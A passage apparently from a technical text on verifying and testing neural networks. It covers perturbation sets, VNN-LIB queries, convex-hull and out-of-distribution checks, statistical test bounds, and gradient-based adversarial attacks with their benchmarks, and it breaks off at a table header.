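For a network whose inputs are sensor readings, the sensors' tolerances are a good starting point for choosing the perturbation set. If the distance is accurate to 50 feet and the direction to 0.01 radians, the set is the box |ρ′ − ρ| ≤ 50, |θ′ − θ| ≤ 0.01, and so on, with a different width for each input. A single ε for all inputs makes little sense unless they are scaled first, since ε = 0.1 would allow a change of about an inch in distance but nearly six degrees in direction.

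When there are no such tolerances, people often use a norm ball, which is the set of all inputs within distance ε of a given input. In the maximum norm, this takes two linear inequalities per input variable. Bollig also encodes the Manhattan distance, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, by adding a variable for the size of each change. A Euclidean ball involves squares, so a tool that accepts only linear constraints has to enclose it in a larger shape.

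Norm balls describe weather and camera movement poorly, because these change thousands of pixels together but in only a few ways. It is often better to describe such a change by its own parameters. For a change in brightness, every pixel xᵢ becomes xᵢ + b, and the claim might be that the label stays correct for all b between −0.2 and 0.2. The picture is fixed, so the new pixels depend linearly on b, and an engineer can put a layer that computes them in front of the network. The verifier then checks a network whose only input is b. Two ReLU units can clip each pixel value t to the range from 0 to 1 by computing max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1).

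A norm ball would need a radius of 0.2 to contain the same changes in brightness. It would then also contain every other pattern of changes up to 0.2 per pixel, including adversarial ones, and a network that handles brightness changes correctly could easily fail on some of these.

A simple model of fog mixes each pixel with a grey level g, so that xᵢ becomes (1 − t)xᵢ + tg. This is again linear in one parameter, t. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a better model needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows. In either case, the proof applies only to the model, which someone still has to compare with real fog.

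Rotation is harder to encode. Each pixel of the rotated picture is a weighted average of nearby original pixels, and the weights depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. One solution is to divide the range of angles into short intervals, calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel can take in each interval, and verify the network on the resulting boxes. The boxes contain every rotated picture but also many pictures that are not rotations. A proof can therefore fail even if no rotation fools the network, and shorter intervals may allow it to succeed.

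### A radius that is too large or too small

If the radius is too large, the correct answer changes within the perturbation set. Suppose two pictures with different correct labels differ by at most 2ε in every pixel. The picture halfway between them is within ε of both, so no classifier can be robust with the correct label at both. For the claim to hold at every sample, ε must therefore be less than half the distance between the closest pair of differently labelled samples. When pixels range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the grey picture with every pixel at 0.5 is in every picture's perturbation set.

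Even a small change to an input can make the right answer unclear. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines the counterexamples that a leading verifier, αβ-CROWN, found for networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. It calls a counterexample a false positive if the network's label is reasonable for the altered picture. In one case, the network changed its answer from 0 to 6, and the altered digit does look like a 6.

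Afzal and colleagues used a panel of nine other networks to classify the digits, and accepted any label that at least three of them gave. For one digit network with ε = 0.03, the panel marked 48 of 695 counterexamples as false positives, or 6.9%. For one photograph network, a panel of 13 marked 12 of 615, or about 2%. They checked the panel's decisions by hand and found mistakes in both directions. Their corrected counts for the digits come to 79 of 695, or 11.4%, although they report 12.86%.

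These false positives seem to come mainly from ambiguous handwriting, since the panel's false-positive share fell for all three digit networks when the radius ε rose from 0.03 to 0.05. For the first network, it fell from 6.9% to 5.6%.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a more lenient property, which allows any label that the panel accepts for the original picture. This reduced the false-positive rate for the same digit network to about 3.2%, again checked by hand. But the verifier could prove the property for only 307 of the 993 pictures, up from 294, so most of the original failures were real. The lenient property also relies on the panel, whose members may share errors. For safety-critical use, which labels are acceptable should depend on the consequences of a mistake. Confusing a 1 with a 7 may be reasonable when the digit is badly written, but not on a sign that gives a bridge's height.

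A radius that is too small produces proofs that are correct but of little use. With ε = 0.03, the perturbation set excludes a brightness change of 0.05 and most small movements of the camera. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which is a distance of 1 in the maximum norm, the largest possible. In a 28-by-28 picture, a rotation of about four degrees has the same effect near the edge. A network could be certified at every test picture with ε = 0.03 and still fail when the camera tilts slightly.

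In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, their guidance on automated vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan object that the neighbourhoods in use are arbitrary and that meaningful ones are hard to define. Defining neighbourhoods by parameters such as brightness or angle partly addresses this objection, because engineers can measure how much these parameters vary in service.

### From neighbourhoods to the operational design domain

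Even many certified neighbourhoods can cover very little of a high-dimensional domain. Filling the unit cube in ten dimensions takes 10 billion cubes of side 0.1, so a million certified cubes fill at most one ten-thousandth of it, and less if they overlap. For a 784-pixel image and ε = 0.03, one box fills at most 0.06^784 of the input space, or about 10^−958.

Volume is a harsh measure, since nearly all of that space consists of noise that no camera would record. Certified accuracy is more useful. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can certify robustness. If this is 90% on a representative test set, the network should classify about 90% of new inputs from the same source both correctly and with certifiable robustness. Like average error, this percentage doesn't show which inputs make up the remainder, and it holds only for that source.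 Khlaaf and Ryan point out that nobody can list all future inputs, and they doubt that robustness around individual points provides much assurance.

Safety engineers start from the operational design domain. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, the general guidance that Khlaaf and Ryan's page accompanies, calls for evidence about all defined operating scenarios in the defined environment. When the inputs are physical quantities, the domain can often be written as inequalities. For example, an aircraft's speed range becomes a limit on v_own. But a domain such as "daylight, dry roads, below 60 km/h" can't be written as simple limits on the pixels of a camera image.

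For a camera, engineers can at least translate the operating domain into sets of inputs one condition at a time. They might represent low light as a range of brightness levels around recorded scenes, and a loose mounting as a range of camera angles. There might be no usable model of a dirty lens, in which case the safety argument needs other evidence for that condition. Engineers also have to consider combinations of conditions, because separate proofs for fog and for rotation do not cover a tilted camera in fog.

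### Why "contains a pedestrian" has no formula

A pedestrian detector would lack a usable property P even if its inputs were described perfectly. No one can write "the picture contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels, so we can't formally state that the network answers "pedestrian" exactly when the picture contains one. Bollig makes the same point about dogs and cats, and adds that if we had such a definition, we probably wouldn't need a neural network. Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that formal verification suits systems with a clear mathematical specification, which engineers could also have programmed by conventional means. The ACAS Xu networks are close to this case because they imitate a table.

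For pictures, people mostly verify local robustness. A person confirms that a photograph contains a pedestrian, and the verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image in a perturbation set around that photograph. The person's judgement replaces the missing formula for what counts as a pedestrian, but only for that photograph and for changes that leave the pedestrian visible. Other properties, such as whether a compressed network agrees with the original, do not depend on what the picture shows. Proving such agreement would be useful, but the two networks would also agree if both missed the same pedestrian.

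A simulator partly solves this problem because it records where it placed each pedestrian. A claim can then cover every position and lighting condition in a stated range. But the claim is about simulated pictures, and extending it to real ones requires evidence that the two are alike in the ways that affect the network's output.

### Writing the claim for a verifier

VNN-LIB is a common language for giving such claims to verifiers, and many of the tools in the annual competition VNN-COMP use it. A query lists conditions, and the verifier checks whether any input satisfies all of them, so the user has to describe a violation. For the third ACAS Xu property, the query would contain the limits on the inputs and the condition that "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the four turns. If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", the property holds. If the user described the desired behaviour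 by mistake, the result would only show whether at least one input produces it.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains the problems with the first version. It had no exact definition of what a query means and no formal grammar, so developers of verifiers adopted incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, each of which could be a list of numbers. To check monotonicity, users had to merge two copies of a network into a new file, so the file they verified was not the one that would run in service.

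Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and an exact meaning for each query, which Roy and colleagues also wrote out in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs. A query can now involve several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values inside hidden layers. The main part of a monotonicity query for Bollig's network, without the limits on its inputs, looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
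  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

A verifier could answer with A = (4, 9) and C = (5, 9). The line "equal-to f" means that both names refer to the same network, so the verifier can reuse its results for one copy on the other. A similar line, "isomorphic-to", is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

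Version 2.0 also requires a number type for each input and output. Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, but many verifiers calculate as if the numbers were exact. A type such as "float32" makes the query about the rounded arithmetic. A user who writes "real", as in the example, allows the verifier to ignore rounding, so a property it proves may still fail when the network runs.

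## Inputs outside the sampled range

A proof about a stated set of inputs does not cover inputs outside that set. Engineers therefore need to be able to recognise such inputs and have some idea of what the network will do with them. The convex hull of the training inputs is an obvious candidate for the boundary, and a computer can test whether a point lies inside the hull without constructing the hull itself.

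### The convex-hull test

A point z lies in the hull of the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ exactly when it is a weighted average of them. The test therefore looks for weights w₁, …, wₙ with

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = z,
w₁ + … + wₙ = 1,
wᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

All the conditions are linear in the weights, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. There is nothing to minimise, so *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* sets the objective to zero and checks only whether a solution exists. This is far easier than listing the faces of the hull.

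In the earlier triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the point (3, 3) has the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The point (8, 8) lies outside the triangle because the only weights that add up to 1 and give that point are −0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and one of them is negative. A dividing line also proves this, since the coordinates of every point in the triangle add up to at most 10, while those of (8, 8) add up to 16. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, looks for such a divide to test whether an image lies outside the hull. He also measures how far outside a point lies by finding the closest weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For (8, 8), the nearest point of the hull is (5, 5), about 4.2 away.

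The test is useless when the inputs have more dimensions than there are samples. Three samples in three-dimensional space form only a triangle, and a new point will almost never lie in its plane.

### Why almost every picture lies outside

Having more samples than dimensions is not enough either. Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. The threshold is about 51 points for 20 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100, but these figures are only a rough guide because the theorem describes the limit as d grows.

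They then measured what share of test pictures fall inside the hull of the training pictures for MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They varied the number of dimensions by cropping the pictures to a central patch or shrinking them. The share inside fell exponentially as the number of pixel values rose, and it became negligible well before the pictures reached full size.

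A network's internal features might have been a better space for the test. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 features that a network trained on ImageNet computes for each picture, and chose 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. These shares of the test pictures fell inside the hull:

| Test pictures | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
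| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Their general conclusion, that new points almost never fall inside the hull above about 100 dimensions, is stronger than their own simulations support. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it made no difference. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing all the data.

The number of samples needed can grow exponentially even when the data have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a few variables are enough to describe them. In another simulation, the data lay on a single winding curve, so one number identified each point. The number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions through which the curve wound. The common reply that pictures have a low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't solve the problem.

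### How far outside, and whether it matters

Networks classify most test pictures correctly even though nearly all of them lie outside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues therefore conclude that the hull is a poor indicator of how well a network generalises, and they call for a better geometrical definition of interpolation and extrapolation. An alarm based on the hull would go off for practically every camera image. Checking whether an input lies inside the hull can still be informative for a controller with five inputs and thousands of training samples.

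How far an input lies from the hull may be more useful to know than whether it lies outside. Yousefzadeh found every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test picture outside the hull, but the farthest CIFAR-10 picture was only about 3,500 away from it, compared with 13,621 across the hull and an average of 4,838 between two training pictures. Random points would lie much farther out. Still, moving a test picture to the hull visibly changed the object in it, so the gap is more than noise. All the CIFAR-10 test pictures were also outside the hull in the 64 features that a trained network computed just before its final layer.

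Yousefzadeh distinguishes moderate extrapolation within a model's scope from extrapolation beyond it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a new photograph of a cat is within scope and a handwritten digit is beyond it. Engineers care about this distinction, but "scope" has no formula, for much the same reason that "contains a pedestrian" has none. Pixel distance is a poor substitute because moving the cat across the frame greatly changes the pixels without changing the correct label.

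The training data do not determine how a model behaves outside their convex hull. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, states that when polynomials have enough parameters, infinitely many of them agree closely throughout the hull but differ outside it. The polynomial a learner ends up with depends on the training procedure.

### Straight lines far from the data

The design of a ReLU network guarantees that its output is exactly linear sufficiently far out in any direction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) give a short proof in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The network has finitely many linear pieces, each over a convex region, so a ray from the origin that leaves a region can never enter it again. The ray therefore crosses finitely many borders and then stays in a single region, where the output is linear.

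A small network shows the consequence. The function

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1)

matches x² at 0, 1 and 2, and joins those points with straight lines. Between 0 and 2 its error is never more than 0.25, as in the table of squares. Beyond 2 both units stay active and the slope stays at 3, so at x = 10 the network returns 28, where the true value is 100. To the right of 2 the error is (x − 1)(x − 2), which grows without limit. To the left of 0 both units are inactive, and the network returns 0 for every negative number.

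More samples would only postpone the problem, since any ReLU network eventually becomes straight and x² never does. The theorem does not specify how soon this happens. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that just outside the training range, straight lines already accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their networks' outputs along directions from the origin. They also prove that, for networks with a single hidden layer, the slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance of order 1/ε. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks trained with infinitesimally small steps, but the experiments showed the same behaviour at various depths and widths.

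In those experiments, networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They extrapolated linear functions well and, with suitable settings, also the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

Even when the target is linear, accurate extrapolation depends on which inputs the network was trained on. Xu and colleagues prove that, under the same idealised training, the network converges to the correct linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some input variables were always positive or one never changed. Suppose a network learns the force of a spring, which is proportional to how far the spring is stretched or compressed. If all the samples come from stretching, they don't determine the slope for compression.

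### Confidence far from the data

In a classifier, the same straight lines can produce near-certainty. Classifiers usually turn their outputs f₁, …, f_K into confidences with the softmax function, which gives category k the value

exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

Far along a ray, every output is linear, so if one rises faster than the others, its lead grows in proportion to the distance. With two categories and a lead that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 73% at a distance of 2 and 99.995% at a distance of 20. Hein and colleagues prove that in almost every direction the confidence in some category tends to 100%, provided no two outputs have the same slope in a region. They consider this condition very weak.

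The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. They multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. When they clipped the scaled images to valid pixel values, at least 98.7% of them still received more than 95% confidence.

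Confidence was also high on ordinary pictures of an unfamiliar kind. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on its own test pictures, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on noise.

Hein and colleagues reduced this by adding noise pictures to the training data and training the network to give every category equal confidence on them, even after the worst possible change of up to 0.3 per pixel. Confidence fell to the minimum of 10% on noise and to 26% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy. But it stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in other categories, so the method worked only on pictures very unlike the training data.

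Some evidence points away from overconfidence. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. This is compatible with the overconfidence result, which is a theorem about the limit along a ray, because the paper reports an observed tendency. A constant is easier to plan for than an arbitrary answer, but it may be no safer, since a steering network that falls back on the average steering angle will drive straight on at a bend.

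### Restricting the inputs

The simplest protection is to use the network only where it has data. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) studies this for optimisation, where a program searches for the input with the best predicted result, such as the strongest concrete mix. Such a search is especially risky because it will pick an input that looks excellent only because of a prediction error. A validity domain is a constraint that keeps the search close to the training data.

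The crudest validity domain is a box from the lowest to the highest sampled value of each input. In the triangle example, it would admit (8, 8), which the hull excludes. The hull can be too strict, so other researchers enlarge it by a chosen margin ε. Both shapes include any gaps inside the data. An isolation forest can detect these gaps because its decision trees split the data until each point is alone, which takes only a few splits for an unusual point. Zhu and Burer cite a 2024 comparison of six methods in which a domain built from an isolation forest was generally the most accurate.

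Their own method requires the input and predicted output, taken as a pair, to lie in the hull of the training pairs. For samples of x² at 0, 1 and 2, the training pairs are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). At x = 1.5 the hull allows outputs from 2.5 to 3, so the test would reject a network that spikes to 12.25 there. It would also reject the true value, 2.25, because it checks whether a prediction is plausible, not whether it is correct. On test problems with known answers, optimising within this hull routinely gave smaller prediction errors at the chosen optimum than optimising within the existing domains.

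Boxes and hulls also suit safety work because linear constraints describe them. The same set can serve as the input set X in a formal claim and as the basis for a run-time check that the proof covers each input. For a box, the check takes two comparisons per input variable. For a hull, it has to find a weight for every sample, which takes a lot of computation when the data set is large.

Where the operational design domain extends beyond the validity domain, the engineer has to collect more data or hand control to a fallback controller.

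### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Boxes and hulls are of little use for camera images, so designers add a detector that gives each input a familiarity score and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 detectors that work with an already trained classifier. Some use only the classifier's outputs, for example by taking its highest confidence as the score, which is then subject to the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues describe. Some limit unusually strong internal signals or remove some of the weights before computing the score. Others measure how far the input's internal features lie from those of the training data, and hybrids combine features with outputs.

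Another approach uses vision-language models, networks trained to match pictures with text. The detector compares a picture with the names of the known categories and with a list of other names, and rejects the picture if the other names fit better.

The usual error measure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones. For one strong ImageNet classifier, with the best detector for each test set, Rozumnyi and colleagues report errors of 1.2% on plant photographs and 48.2% on the hardest of the older sets. Some older sets contain pictures of categories the classifier was trained on, which inflates the error. On NINCO, whose makers checked for such pictures, the error was 16.9%.

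Their new, much harder set has 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that were labelled as a known category but show something else, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled "electric ray". The best combination of classifier and detector accepted 64.4% of them. The best vision-language detector, which used a language model's list of similar-looking things, accepted about 51%. When the researchers supplied the true names of the unfamiliar objects, the error fell to 6%. The model could therefore separate the pictures, but only if someone knew in advance which unfamiliar objects might appear.

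Other benchmarks show that unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that OpenMax, an older detector, accepted 48% of CIFAR-100 photographs and 23% of handwritten digits as familiar on a network trained on CIFAR-10. In *BootOOD* (2025), another existing detector, DICE, accepted 80% of similar pictures and 54% of dissimilar ones. *RankOOD* (2025) instead measures the probability that a familiar picture scores higher than an unfamiliar one. When the score was the network's highest confidence, this probability was 83% with similar pictures and 90% with dissimilar ones.

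A detector whose threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs rejects the other 5%. If it checked ten familiar pictures a second from a camera, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Changing the threshold to reduce false alarms would let more unfamiliar inputs through.

All these figures are benchmark averages, and the worst case is much worse. When Hein and colleagues altered noise images to raise the CIFAR-10 network's confidence, a detector based on that confidence accepted all of them.

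### Limits on what a detector can learn

Better detectors will not remove the difficulty entirely. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 paper on when detection is possible at all. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of samples grows. The same guaranteed rate must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

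They prove that no algorithm can learn the best detector in every case when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose that unfamiliar inputs look nothing like familiar ones in one world and exactly like them in another. An algorithm trained only on familiar inputs sees the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same detector. If unfamiliar inputs are common, the best detector accepts familiar-looking inputs in the first world but rejects them in the second, so the algorithm's detector can't be the best in both.

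Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are 256^784 possible pictures of MNIST size, so a guarantee that depends on finiteness may need an impractical number of samples. There are also positive results, including for unfamiliar pictures that clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that no one should expect a detector that works everywhere.

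Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such theory too pessimistic. They show that several negative results become positive if uniform learnability is replaced with non-uniform learnability, which roughly means that the number of samples needed may differ from case to case. This is reassuring about what algorithms can eventually achieve, but less helpful to someone who has to approve a particular detector, because the number of samples required may depend on facts that nobody knows yet.

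### Building in what is known

Knowledge of the problem can make extrapolation reliable even when the training data alone does not. If an engineer knows that the target is x², the network can take x² as its input instead of x. The target is then a straight line in that input, and a network that has learned this line returns 100 at x = 10. The same approach applies to braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed at constant deceleration.

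Xu and colleagues use this to explain why graph neural networks, which process points and the links between them, can work on much larger graphs than they trained on. In a shortest-path problem, the distance to a point is the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the length of the link from that neighbour. If the designer builds the minimum operation into the network, the learned part only has to add, which is linear. However, the designer has to know the right operation or find it by extensive search. Networks with other nonlinear units also depended on a match with the target function. Those with tanh units, which level off at both ends, extrapolated a tanh function well but not other functions. Monotone and Lipschitz-limited designs build in weaker knowledge, about the direction or steepness of the response.

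*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a training method that can be used when no formula is available but there are data from several sets of conditions. The method penalises differences in error between those conditions. In one experiment, a digit's colour predicted its label better than its shape did, but colour's reliability varied between the training conditions, and its link with the label was reversed in the test. The penalty led the network to rely on shape. If colour had been equally reliable in all the training conditions, there would have been no difference to penalise, so the engineer has to choose training conditions that vary in the respects that may change in service.

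## Testing and searching for failures

The most direct way to check a claim about a network is to run the network on some of the inputs the claim covers. If no test fails, what the tester can conclude depends on how they chose the inputs. Random tests can put a statistical upper bound on how often the network fails. A deliberate search is better at finding the network's worst errors, but it can't prove the network has none.

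### What random tests prove

Suppose inputs come from some distribution and a network fails on a fraction p of them. If a tester draws n inputs independently from that distribution, the chance that the network fails on none of them is (1 − p)^n. For p = 3/n this is about 5%. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty such test runs would be free of failures.

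With 3,000 tests and no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A bound of one in a billion, the order of magnitude of the strictest aviation targets, takes about three billion tests without a failure, or nine and a half years at ten tests a second. A single failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the 1.5 million simulated encounters for ACAS Xu had been independent and none had failed, the bound would have been two in a million.

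The tests have to be independent, and frames from recorded video are not. An hour of video at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, but if the scene changes once a minute, it provides closer to 60 independent tests. The bound on the failure rate is then 5% instead of 0.008%.

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of input dimensions. However, it covers only average behaviour, so the network can still fail throughout a whole region. If the network fails throughout one of the 10 billion cells of side 0.1 in the ten-dimensional unit cube, a million uniformly random tests have a chance of about one in 10,000 of hitting that cell. A 95% chance would take 30 billion tests.

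Airbus had this difficulty with networks that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues report in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024) that the company used to check stability by sampling random points around each input. They describe this approach as incomplete and computationally demanding, because the samples had to cover so many input variables evenly.

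### When conditions in use differ from the tests

The 3/n bound holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. Suppose a network passes 3,000 tests without a failure, and night pictures make up 1% of those tests but half of the pictures it receives in winter. Night pictures are 50 times as common in use as in the tests, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 5%. In general, if no kind of input is more than r times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most r × 3/n. If a condition occurs in use but never occurred in the tests, no such r exists, so this method gives no bound.

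Testers can avoid this by testing each condition separately. If the network passes 3,000 tests by day and another 3,000 at night, its failure rate is at most 0.1% in each condition, and the mix of day and night no longer matters. Each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so the confidence that both hold is about 90%. This works only for conditions that someone thought to separate, and the night test pictures must still resemble those the network will receive at night. It doesn't help against an attacker, who can choose the same rare input every time.

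### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers who know the operating conditions can also choose inputs systematically. The simplest way is to use a grid, giving each condition a few values and testing every combination. Ten conditions with four values each already give about a million combinations (4^10).

Pairwise coverage takes far fewer tests. It requires that for any two conditions, every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. With two kinds of light, two road surfaces and two states of the lens, these four tests are enough:

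- day, dry road, clean lens
- day, wet road, dirty lens
- night, dry road, dirty lens
- night, wet road, clean lens

For the ten conditions above, a few dozen tests would be enough. Pairwise coverage works for faults triggered by one or two conditions, but a network that fails only at night on a wet road with a dirty lens would pass all four tests. A network could also handle the one picture used to test a combination and fail on another picture of the same combination, because this kind of coverage can be achieved without testing more than one input for each combination.

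Software testers measure how much of a program's code their tests execute. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) adapted this idea to neural networks with neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Tests can easily reach high coverage while revealing little about the network. For example, the earlier network max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) imitates x². The single test x = 2 activates both units, so neuron coverage is 100%, and the output is exactly right. At x = 10, the same two units are active, but the output is wrong by 72.

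*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that test sets with higher neuron coverage revealed fewer defects and that their inputs were less natural. If no test has activated a unit, that is a reason to test more, but high coverage is weak evidence that a network is safe.

### Following the gradient to a failure

A tester with access to the network's weights can do much better than guess. The gradient shows how the output responds to a small change in each input, and the standard program libraries for training also compute it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses it to search a perturbation set for the input with the highest loss. In the maximum norm it works as follows:

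1. Start at a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the set, by moving any coordinate that has gone too far to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then restart from other random points.

The search can be followed by hand on Bollig's exact maximum network. The claim is that the output is at least 3 everywhere within 0.1 of (3, 2), so the search moves towards lower outputs. Only the first input affects the output in this box. Starting at (3, 2) with α = 0.04, the search lowers the first input to 2.96, 2.92 and then 2.88, which the projection moves back to 2.9. The first step already gives a counterexample, and the third reaches the lowest output in the box.

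*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses typical settings for photographs, with a radius of 8/255 per pixel, a step of 2/255, and 10 or 20 steps. Four steps in one direction take a pixel from its original value to the edge of the set, so the remaining steps can correct earlier ones. Goodfellow and colleagues' original attack was a single step of size ε.

Airbus compared PGD with an exact verifier on its stress networks. The property allowed every load to change by up to 5% and required each predicted stress to change by no more than 5%, or by no more than 1 if the prediction was small. For a network trained briefly, 20 steps of PGD found violations for 442 of 1,000 test inputs, and the verifier proved the property for the other 558. For a network trained much longer, PGD found violations for 448 inputs and the verifier proved the property for the remaining 552.

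PGD had therefore found every unstable input, in about 11 seconds per network, while the verifier alone took 267 seconds for the first network and 1,091 for the second. But only the verifier could show that the search had missed nothing. The networks were research prototypes with many failures, and Ducoffe and colleagues expect that finding failures in more stable networks may require stronger attacks.

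### Why a failed search proves nothing

PGD follows the local slope, so it can stop at a point that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the set. It can also get stuck where the gradient is zero. For example, if a designer rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the search never leaves its starting point. Larger changes may still fool the network as easily as they would without the rounding.

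In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They found this problem in seven, which relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. They broke six of these completely and the other partially, under the conditions that each defence's designers had set.

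Their methods were fairly simple. For steps like rounding, they ran the defended network normally but replaced the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. For defences that made random changes to each input, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The original evaluations had shown only that one search had failed.

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to make evaluations more reliable. It is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these targets particular wrong labels. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, using the network's outputs but not its gradients. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks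 fail.

A network can appear robust under one attack and fail under another. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) includes tests of a face-recognition network with a defence meant to protect its training data. With ε = 0.031, the network kept an accuracy of 88.8% under Square, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each of two versions of PGD. When all four attacks were used together, the accuracy fell to zero, because they succeeded on different pictures.

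*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing tool that looks for such problems before the main evaluation. One of its checks compares attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't, and treats a discrepancy above 0.15 as a warning. This can expose a useless gradient, but passing the check does not show that the attacks are strong enough.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. *MeanSparse* (2024) proposed modifying trained networks with an operator that suppresses small deviations of their internal features from the average. It reported a record robust accuracy of 72.08% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, up from 71.07% for the same network without the operator. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such results, now lists the modified network at 68.94%. That figure comes from PGD combined with the 2018 method of replacing an awkward step when computing the gradient.

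The same happened with a stronger network. The operator seemed to raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but the adapted attack lowered it to 73.10%. In both cases, the apparent improvement was an artefact of the unadapted attack. Another defence's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers used pictures altered to fool the ordinary network it was built on.

### Robust accuracy on current benchmarks

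As of April 2026, the best network on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list has an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered pictures. Its robust accuracy, which is its accuracy under attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255 (in the maximum norm), is 73.71%. The attacks therefore cause errors on about 20% of the pictures, in addition to the 6% the network gets wrong without them. An ordinarily trained network on the same list has an accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The best entry from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

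*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the top AutoAttack results for the leaderboard's other data sets and norms. For CIFAR-100, RobustBench also has results from later attacks.

| Pictures | Norm and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
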